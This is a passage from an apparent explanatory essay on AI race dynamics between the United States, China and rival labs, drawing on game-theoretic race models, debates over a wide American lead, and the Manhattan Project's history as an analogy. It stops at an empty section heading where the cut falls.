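Advocates of racing mostly argue about the last claim and take the others for granted. The claim that American dominance would be good doesn't specify for whom. When pressed, its defenders usually say they mean for Western or democratic values, or for people in general. But a decisive advantage could also give power to a few officials and company heads, whose values might then change. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States,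 in which case the winning bloc's own citizens would lose too.

Governments are unlikely to risk their security on the hope that it will not matter who builds the AI. Some writers hope this because they think a sufficiently intelligent AI would adopt the values that people would hold if they were impartial and perfectly rational. If they are right, enmity should be zero, because either side's AI would do the same thing. But philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would agree about morality, and an AI might recognise what is right without acting on it.

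More practically, a leader can make losing less frightening. If the runner-up believed that it would share in the benefits and keep its independence, its enmity would fall, and the leader could take more precautions. In the basic model with a gap of 0.2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. But a promise of this is hard to make believable, since a winner with a decisive advantage could break it.

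### A laggard that has not given up

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that learn as they race, and ask when each would use a dangerous technology before understanding it. They vary how much each state knows compared with the other, how severe the trade-off is between safety and performance, and how much enmity there is between the two states.

Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and may rise by one level each round. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to both sides.

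Suppose that both states are at level 2. If they both wait until one masters the technology, each will lose half the time, so each expects −e/2. A state could instead deploy a weaker version now. Let p be the probability that this ends the race, whether by victory or by disaster, and let r be the probability that it causes a disaster. Deploying is better than waiting only if

p × e/2 > r

When p = 0.13 and r = 0.01, values within the range plotted in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, both states wait if enmity is below about 0.15.

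If one state is at level 1 and the other at level 2, the laggard's attempt has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and only a 2 percent chance of winning. If knowledge grows slowly, the laggard will almost certainly lose by waiting, so it compares roughly 0.13 × e with 0.11 and waits unless enmity is above about 0.85. Above that level, it thinks defeat nearly as bad as disaster and will make an attempt that is over five times as likely to end in disaster as in victory.

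A close race can be either more or less dangerous than an uneven one. When enmity is moderate, the laggard holds back while it is behind, and the danger rises when it catches up. When enmity is very high and the laggard has technology that might just work, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance at less risk. A laggard with no real chance gives up, which is often the safest situation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare the dangerous laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. They write that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Russia might sacrifice safety to catch up, but they would not expect Britain to do so.

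The leader's behaviour depends partly on what it expects from the laggard. If it expects the laggard to gamble, the leader may take more risk itself to win before the laggard causes a disaster. If it expects both sides to be cautious once they are level, it may wait and let the laggard catch up.

Making a technology safer does not always help either. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version available if its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20 percent. If that risk falls below about 17 percent, they use it at every stage of the race. Research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Bitter enemies hold back only at higher levels of risk, so a modest improvement in safety is less likely to lead them to use a technology they would otherwise have avoided.

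In the main version of the model, the technology becomes perfectly safe once knowledge reaches a certain level. Nobody knows whether this is true of superintelligence, but a version without this assumption gave largely similar results. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also focused on the least dangerous equilibrium wherever there were several, so real states might end up in a more dangerous one.

### The case for a wide lead

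Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard to get well ahead. His book-length essay *Situational Awareness* claims, as Kannegieter (2024) reports, that the survival of the free world is at stake. It also argues that a healthy lead would help safety, because the leading country could use part of it for extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a year or two would leave a reasonable margin for this, but a lead of a month or two would not. In his view, the United States could then negotiate from strength to set up an international system for keeping superintelligence safe.

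The basic model supports part of this argument. When the rival is a bitter enemy and information is public, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.1 to 0.5. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that a moderate lead over a hostile and still capable rival can be more dangerous than no lead. The leader therefore has to get far enough ahead for the rival to give up, and it may pass through the most dangerous part of the race on the way.

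Neither model includes how a rival responds when a country tries to get ahead. Mateusz points out that the Manhattan Project led to a Soviet bomb, and that each side in the space race kept trying to outdo the other. If China answers an American programme with an equal one, the gap stays the same and both sides have less time for safety. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related objection that presenting AI as a struggle for national survival helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes.

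China might also try to stop the American programme by force. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without a preventive war, and then disarm or intimidate Beijing at an acceptable cost. They concede that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, which is when Aschenbrenner wants the leading side to slow down and work on safety.

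Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else can do, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the danger, because competitors are already taking less care over safety and security to keep up. The race models partly support Kreps when rivals are friendly or far apart in the race, because openness often reduces risk in those cases, but they count against her when hostile rivals are nearly level. Speed also leaves less time for safety work, however much the two sides know about each other.

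### What a lead would be for

The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, by the writer Gwern, considers what would happen if the United States won the AI race by a year. Once other countries knew that such AI was possible, they would rush to copy, steal or build their own. The United States could use its year to hack their programmes, ask the United Nations to authorise air strikes, or offer them a share of the technology if they stop. It could also do nothing and enjoy the economic growth. Gwern suspects that governments would choose some easy stopgap, and that advocates of racing have not said which plan they have in mind or why anyone would carry it out. Asking the new AI for a better idea doesn't count as a plan. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union could catch up, which would have kept the American lead, but the United States was never likely to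 do it.

Dario Amodei proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them, and gain a clear lead in AI. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, and would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy. Eventually its adversaries would find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

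Mateusz thinks the plan depends on China being unable to catch up in the meantime. Even great superiority might not be enough to impose terms. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the governments it wanted. It also passed up chances to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s and North Korea in the early 2000s, before either became a more dangerous nuclear power. Mateusz concludes that there is little point in racing for a lead over China if the United States would not use it against China.

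A country that leads the race can use its lead to work on safety without coercing anyone, but this protects the world only from the leader's own mistakes. The rival might finish its own AI a year later, perhaps after taking much less care. To reduce that risk, the leader would also have to share what it had learned. Rendall and colleagues think it would have reason to, since no country gains from a rival losing control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

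In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe another use for a lead: the leader shares other technical discoveries if the laggard gives up one dangerous technology. When the prize for being first is large, this bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

All of these plans rely on the winner choosing to use its lead for safety or for a bargain. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how his predictions turned out, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Governments responded with commercial deals and looser export controls, which he had not expected. This seriously weakens the case for a wide lead, which depends less on how fast AI improves than on what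 governments would do with it.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Advocates of a race often say that China will race whatever the United States does. If so, American restraint would only give China the lead, and the objection that racing provokes a rival would be much weaker. But if China's choice depends on what the United States does, the United States may be starting the race it fears.

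American leaders talk about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's aim of "global AI dominance". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that it was important to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". American policy is less consistent than this language. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell its highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would probably not do so if it believed that a decisive advantage was months away, because the chips could help its main rival catch up.

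China also wants to lead in AI. Its State Council, the national cabinet, issued an AI development plan in 2017, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes heavy state investment in Chinese chip production. But a country can want better factories, armies and chips without aiming for superintelligence. Mateusz reviewed the evidence in early 2025 and found that the Communist Party treated AI as one major priority among many and was mostly interested in particular uses for it. The party had taken no clear position on whether to pursue AI that would give it a decisive advantage. When a congressional commission called for an American Manhattan Project in 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China had such a goal.

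Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view in 2026. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or acting in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote in a 2026 book chapter that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from it. On this point Rendall and colleagues cite, among other works, *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), in which Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors discuss technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race.

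The threat could be real even if some people have an interest in exaggerating it, and there is some evidence that it is. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. China could also have a secret programme, although one large enough to overtake the American companies would need a great many chips and large buildings to house them. Chinese AI companies' much lower revenue limits what they can do, but it is not much of a guide to what they want. The public evidence shows that China is competing hard in AI, but not that it is racing to superintelligence.

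Middle powers do not belong clearly to either bloc. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France, India, China and dozens of other countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Many middle powers would suffer from a disaster they had no part in causing. Taiwan has another reason to worry, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a war over the island more likely. Some middle powers might also become competitors. A 2020 survey found 72 projects to build human-level AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

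In theory, a middle power could reduce the danger by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* raises both possibilities but advises caution, since it may be better to reduce enmity by building institutions that both sides trust. Outsiders would also struggle to tell which kind of laggard they were dealing with, and helping the wrong one could make the race more dangerous.

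The United States and China are closer to opposed blocs than to similar countries. Their enmity should still be well below 1, because a safe AI built by either would leave most people in both countries alive. The gap of about seven months is harder to interpret, but it is too small to make China give up and perhaps large enough to leave it frustrated, which is dangerous if enmity is high. The leading American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, and they share a country and a government. Their race may be more like a race between friendly rivals 0.05 apart, where the risk was 80 percent.

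Governments' beliefs may matter as much as any of these facts. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, even when they are mistaken. It also depends on what they expect from each other. If American leaders wrongly think that China is racing to superintelligence, they will give up safety to stay ahead of it.

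## The atomic bomb as a historical test

The history of the atomic bomb includes both kinds of rivalry, one between the United States and Britain, which were similar countries with a common enemy, and one between the United States and the Soviet Union, which led opposed blocs. But the American project began as a race against Germany, which gave up on building a bomb before the United States had spent most of the project's money.

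### The race against Germany

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms, which raised the possibility of a bomb, and Szilard and other refugees from the Nazis feared that Germany would build one first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, who set up a small committee on uranium that achieved little. In 1941 British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. The American committee's chairman locked the British papers in a safe, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody was acting on them. Roosevelt approved a larger effort that October, and in 1942 the Army took it over as the Manhattan Project.

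Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. Its experts expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers. By one account, the physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would leave the atmosphere intact. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) writes that the Germans explored the possibility of a bomb but never committed the resources for a real production programme. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, three months after Germany's decision.

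In the autumn of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb programme to deter. He resigned, and was the only scientist to leave for that reason, although others at Los Alamos knew enough to reach the same conclusion. Officials reportedly threatened to deport him if he told anyone why he had left.

Work on the bomb continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. According to Wellerstein, the Americans had meant the bomb as a deterrent, but as the project grew, its leaders came to assume that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy on the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned President Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and to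 make the decision himself, but the petition never reached him. Scholars still disagree about how much the bombings contributed to Japan's surrender.

How much the mistake about Germany changed history is also unclear. Without it, the bomb might have come as much as a decade later, because a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the cost. That is a guess, and the delay might have been shorter because British scientists had already shown that a bomb was feasible. The fear was reasonable in 1939, when German scientists had just discovered fission. It is harder to excuse how little the project changed in 1944, when evidence showed that Germany was not close to a bomb.

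### What the project cost, and who knew

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). In its most expensive year it took 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product. The same share of GDP today would be about $122 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. The project employed around 125,000 people at its peak, nearly one in every thousand Americans. About 80 percent of the money went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb.

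The Manhattan Project cost far more than anyone had planned. An early estimate for the years to 1944 was $148 million. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific administrator, guessed $400 million, about a fifth of the eventual bill. He also told Roosevelt that defending the request before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The first money therefore came from the president's discretionary funds, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman. In February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to effectively unlimited funding, still knowing almost nothing about the project. Fear of Germany explains why the project began, but secrecy also helped it keep growing, because hardly anyone outside it could ask whether the threat remained.

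### Whether a test could ignite the atmosphere

An atomic explosion heats the air around it. If the air became hot enough, its atomic nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and make more nuclei fuse. The reaction would spread around the world if each stage produced more energy than it lost.

According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere in 1942 and worked on it with Emil Konopinski. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists both men, along with Hans Bethe and others, as attending a meeting on fusion in Berkeley that July. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that Konopinski showed before the first test that the atmosphere could not ignite. He, Teller and a colleague named Marvin did not set out the argument formally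 until 1946, the year after the test.

They found that hot air always loses energy through radiation faster than fusion can supply it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions was "likely to be started", whatever the temperature. They were disquieted by how far the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, fell at extreme temperatures. But only bombs much larger than any under consideration could produce such heat, and even then the air would lose further energy to light, making a chain reaction impossible.

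People have since quoted a risk of three in a million that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but the 1946 report contains no estimate of probability. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* accepts that the physicists had ruled out the danger fairly definitively, but questions how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number.

Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago, thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the race models' terms, his enmity was below 1 even towards Hitler's Germany. The calculation showed that the risk was low enough to continue, so he never had to persuade the government to stop the project.

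Some nervousness remained. Before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. This annoyed Groves at first, but he later decided that it had calmed people down. When the flash came, James Conant, another of the project's leaders, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. The project was also under pressure to keep to the schedule. By then the main rivalry was with the Soviet Union, and Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam. A postponement would have sent him into the talks without knowing whether he had a working bomb.

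The government took less care over what would happen if the bomb worked. The secretary of war appointed a committee on post-war questions in May 1945, two months before the test. Wellerstein describes its thinking about the international order as very vague.

### Britain and the United States

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States. Roosevelt suggested in October that the two countries coordinate their work or even combine it, but Churchill took until December to answer, and British officials doubted that the Americans could keep secrets. In July 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". The American leaders soon decided they could do without British help, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, saw little reason to share when his country was doing "ninety percent of the work". The Americans began to withhold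 information, Britain stopped sending scientists, and the exchange broke down.

Britain then considered building a bomb alone. A single uranium enrichment plant might have cost £50 million, and the whole effort would have needed some 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel. It probably would not have finished before the war in Europe ended. British officials preferred to approach the Americans again. The Americans had meanwhile found that they wanted a few British scientists after all.

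Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Its terms, printed in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), committed the two countries never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling anyone else about it. Scientists working on the same problem would exchange information fully. The terms for sharing information on the design and running of large plants were much looser, and Groves used them to withhold a good deal. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. Britain gave up its own wartime project and sent its scientists to North America.

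Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the next April, and nobody in Washington could find the American copy of the agreement. Someone had apparently misfiled it, thinking that "Tube Alloys", the code name for the bomb work, referred to naval guns or boiler tubes. Congress didn't know about the agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), banned exchanging information on industrial uses with any other nation until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. It also created a category of "restricted data", covering weapons and the production of their materials, and allowed the death penalty for disclosing it with intent to harm the United States. British scientists still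 working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

The two governments had already fallen out by then. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Gordon Arneson, describes how Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, disagreed about what the promise of "full and effective cooperation" meant. Attlee thought Britain had earned help with its plants by giving up its own wartime work, but Truman said he had only meant basic science. Hostility towards the Soviet Union was now also damaging cooperation between the allies. American officials were uneasy about plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and sharing became still harder to defend after the discovery that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had spied for the Soviet Union.

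In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. They resented the end of American help, worried about losing great-power status, and feared that the United States would withdraw from the world and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. The Americans, meanwhile, needed Britain's uranium. The two countries had split new ore equally since 1946, and Britain was stockpiling more than it could use while the American programme ran short. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore, Britain got limited exchanges in nine technical areas, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed, ending Britain's say over the use of the bomb.

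Britain tested its own bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The United States changed its law and resumed close cooperation with Britain in 1958.

As the race models predict, low enmity between the United States and Britain gave neither country a reason to cut safety to beat the other. But friendship alone did not keep them sharing information. The Americans shared most when Britain had scientists, ore or weapons expertise to offer. Britain still wanted its own bomb in case the United States changed its mind.

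### The Soviet Union and the four-year lead

The project kept its secrets from Congress much better than from Soviet intelligence. A Soviet agent, Ursula Kuczynski, reported details of the Quebec Agreement to Moscow on 4 September 1943, sixteen days after Roosevelt and Churchill signed it. The congressional committee on atomic energy first heard about the agreement in May 1947. Kuczynski's source was probably Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist who worked on the British project and later at Los Alamos. John Cairncross had already given Moscow the British report of 1941. Groves tried to limit the damage from any one spy by telling people only what they needed for their own work, but a few well-placed physicists knew a great deal.

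The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American officials had expected it to need about a decade. Historians disagree about how much spying sped up the work. Some believe the Soviet Union could not have caught up in four years without it. Wellerstein rejects the idea, popular in Washington at the time, that there was a single atomic "secret" to steal. The American budget gives some support to his view. Stolen drawings could help the Soviet Union avoid false starts, but it still had to find uranium and build the plants, which had taken most of the American money.

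For those four years the United States had the kind of lead over a hostile power that advocates of an AI race want, but it did little with it. Believing the monopoly would last, the government let its expensive plants run down until the late 1940s and had no coherent policy on atomic energy at home or abroad. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) records that in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill refused to tell the world about the bomb with a view to international control, and ordered enquiries into the physicist Niels Bohr. Later proposals for control also failed, and historians disagree about whether American indifference or Stalin's distrust was more to blame.

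Race models usually assume that competitors know equally much about each other. In the race for the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union knew far more about the American program than the Americans knew about the Soviet one. The Americans raced hardest against Germany, which had already stopped trying to build a bomb, and then slowed down while the Soviet Union caught up.

### What carries over to AI

The United States and the Soviet Union later made mistakes similar to the one about Germany. In the mid-1950s American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had about 30 of these bombers in 1956 and only ever made 93. In the 1970s the Soviet Union assumed that the United States was secretly keeping its biological weapons, which President Nixon had given up, and ran the largest biological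 weapons programme in history. These cases suggest that a government should keep checking its rival's progress after its own project has begun, and should let someone outside the project see the findings. They don't prove that China has no plan to race to superintelligence. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, surprised the United States, so a government shouldn't assume that its rival is slow either.

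The ignition calculation is a poor guide to the safety of AI. A few physicists could settle whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they knew which reactions were possible and could compare the energy gained with the energy lost. Nobody has a comparable calculation for how a more capable AI will behave. The bomb's main danger also came from its use, while Shulman and Armstrong feared that AI's would come from its development.

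Theft would also matter more with AI than it did with the bomb. The Soviet Union still had to build an industry after it had the designs, and uranium was scarce enough that two allies bargained over their shares. AI chips are also scarce and countable, but a thief who copies a model's weights has a finished model and needs only enough chips to run it.

The atomic bomb strengthened the governments that had it. Building it took soldiers, officials and a huge workforce, and the government was the only customer. Some of the scientists lost their influence, including Szilard and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, whose security clearance the government later withdrew. But a bomb could not collect taxes or command an army, so even the most successful nuclear programme gave a government no reason to fear being replaced, whereas advanced AI might.

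The wartime project may also be the wrong part of nuclear history to compare with AI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, prefers the late 1950s and early 1960s, when both superpowers had nuclear weapons and were competing to build more, and he uses the parallel to argue for détente. That period resembles the present in one respect, because the United States and China both have advanced AI. But by then each superpower could threaten terrible retaliation, while neither side in an AI race can be sure it could still retaliate if the other gained a decisive advantage.

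## How rivalry changes what is spent, and on what

Fear of Germany increased spending on the atomic bomb, and rivalry can increase spending on AI in the same way. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are both speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Rivalry also changes how a developer divides its money between capability research, which makes AI more powerful, and safety research. Safety research can therefore get more money but a smaller share of the total.

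A hypothetical lab spends $100 million a year, $10 million of it on safety. When a rival appears, investors raise the budget to $400 million, and the lab spends $20 million of it on safety. Safety spending doubles, but its share of the budget falls from 10 to 5 percent because capability spending rises from $90 million to $380 million.

Whether the lab's AI becomes safer depends on how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe this with two formulas. A lab buys computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety:

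performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the lab is. The exponents α and β set how quickly extra compute produces results, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the lab starts with a 10 percent risk of disaster, or odds of 9 to 1 against it. The bigger budget lowers the risk to about 7 percent if θ is 0 and raises it to about 14 percent if θ is 1. The risk stays the same if θ is just under 0.5. If the lab had kept safety at 10 percent of its budget, that threshold would have been 1, so a falling safety share means that growth raises the risk at many more values of θ. Nobody knows the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does.

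### Why safety goes short

A lab that takes a precaution bears the whole delay, but its rivals share the protection. Suppose there are three labs, and a precaution costs the lab that takes it $6 million in lost time but saves each of the three $3 million in expected losses from a disaster. A lab acting alone pays $6 million and gets back $3 million, so it skips the precaution. If all three acted, each would pay $6 million and get back $9 million. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and none of the labs gains much advantage over the others by skipping the precaution, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out.

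*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build AGI, or roughly human-level AI. In the model, an industry split among more competitors puts more of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

They also find that each firm expects to gain from AGI on average, even after allowing for the risk, until the number of firms passes a critical level. Beyond that level, firms expect to lose on average but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

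The number of firms also determines whether extra money makes the race safer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the chance of disaster if there are few firms and raises it if there are many. Rationing chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. The model may also explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions, since an industry-wide rule would relieve the pressure on each of them to give up safety.

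### Cheaper compute and subsidies

Governments can influence the price of compute through taxes, subsidies and export controls. Jensen and colleagues used their model to ask when a higher price would make a race between two labs safer.

A higher price for compute makes both labs buy less of it for performance and for safety. If the labs are identical, this reduces the risk of disaster only when θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and cheaper compute leads the labs to double their use of both kinds. The odds of avoiding a disaster then fall by about 16 percent if θ is 1.5, but rise by about 19 percent if θ is 0.5.

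The effect of subsidising one lab's compute is less predictable. A very large subsidy can bring the risk of disaster close to zero, because the other lab can no longer compete and the favoured one can shift its spending to safety. A small subsidy may raise the risk, because the lab uses much of it to race. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize is fixed. If a more powerful AI were worth more to the lab even without a rival, the lab would keep spending on performance.

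Jensen and colleagues found that when a government can afford only a moderate subsidy, giving it to the more careful lab often lowers safety, because the less careful lab takes less care in order to keep up. Helping the careful lab is reliably better only if its rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve, and only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. When safety gets much harder as performance rises, it is usually better to help the more productive lab, which can then be more careful. If the difficulty rises very steeply, giving no subsidy may be best.

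Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values, so these results are regularities, not proofs. The subsidy also pays for compute that the lab can use however it likes. A discount that required a certain level of safety might work better, and they suggest studying it in later research.

### How three labs divide their compute

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, from November 2026, follows three labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses the best human experts in every field. When the labs race, they give 45 percent of their compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research, so the whole period takes 18 months, with half of the progress in the last three.

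Keeping a powerful system in use adds some risk every month, and training a stronger one adds some at every step. Safety research reduces all later risk, and a year of it at the 5 percent share cuts that risk to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Slowing down therefore exposes the world to each system for longer, but it also gives labs time to learn more about safety before they build the next one.

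Gan then asks how much a month's delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a lab will accept the delay. He sums the monthly risks into a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

A lab that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25 percent in value because it gets its reward sooner, and another 2.5 percent because it is more likely to win the commercial prize. Against this 2.75 percent it sets the danger its speed adds. That danger threatens all three labs equally, but each counts only its own third of the expected loss. If V is the cut in cumulative hazard when all three labs delay by a month, a racing lab accepts the delay only if

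V/3 ≥ 2.75%, and so V ≥ 8.25%

Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so none loses its place in the race, and each is protected by the others' restraint as well as its own. They accept another month of delay if V is at least 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower than without the rule.

| | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
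| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No advantage in the contest from speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A rule that left capability research with 0.06 percent of all compute would be close to a ban. The version that allows only a year's delay is easier to imagine, but it still leaves a nearly 50 percent chance of catastrophe.

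The contest for the prize and the uncounted harm to others both speed up the race, and each makes the other's effect worse. Because a lab counts only a third of the harm it causes, every reward for speed has three times the effect. Removing the contest lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent. Keeping the contest but making labs count all the harm from their own research lowers it to 33 percent. The contest explains 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it before the uncounted harm, and 39 percent if he removes it after, for an average of 65 percent.

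Requiring more safety research lowers the risk much less if labs can respond by speeding up. In the model, if every lab must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent. Without that rule, the racing labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, which leaves none for serving customers. The model probably exaggerates this speedup, because it leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, and no real company could go without that revenue for long.

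Gan finds the same kind of response when safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent improvement would reduce the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds, in a model of two firms, that racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed of AI development.

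Gan concludes that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, does not slow the race. The accord lets each lab choose how much capability research to do, so labs gain as much from speed as before. The audits could still reduce the risk by improving safety work, but Gan's model does not measure how well they do so.

Restraint by one lab achieves little more. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a firm's credible commitment to caution would slow its competitors. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and if the prize is small enough, they respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

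Complete openness would slow the labs as much as the common rule would. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would advance all three equally, and none could get ahead. But in practice companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### How far to trust the numbers

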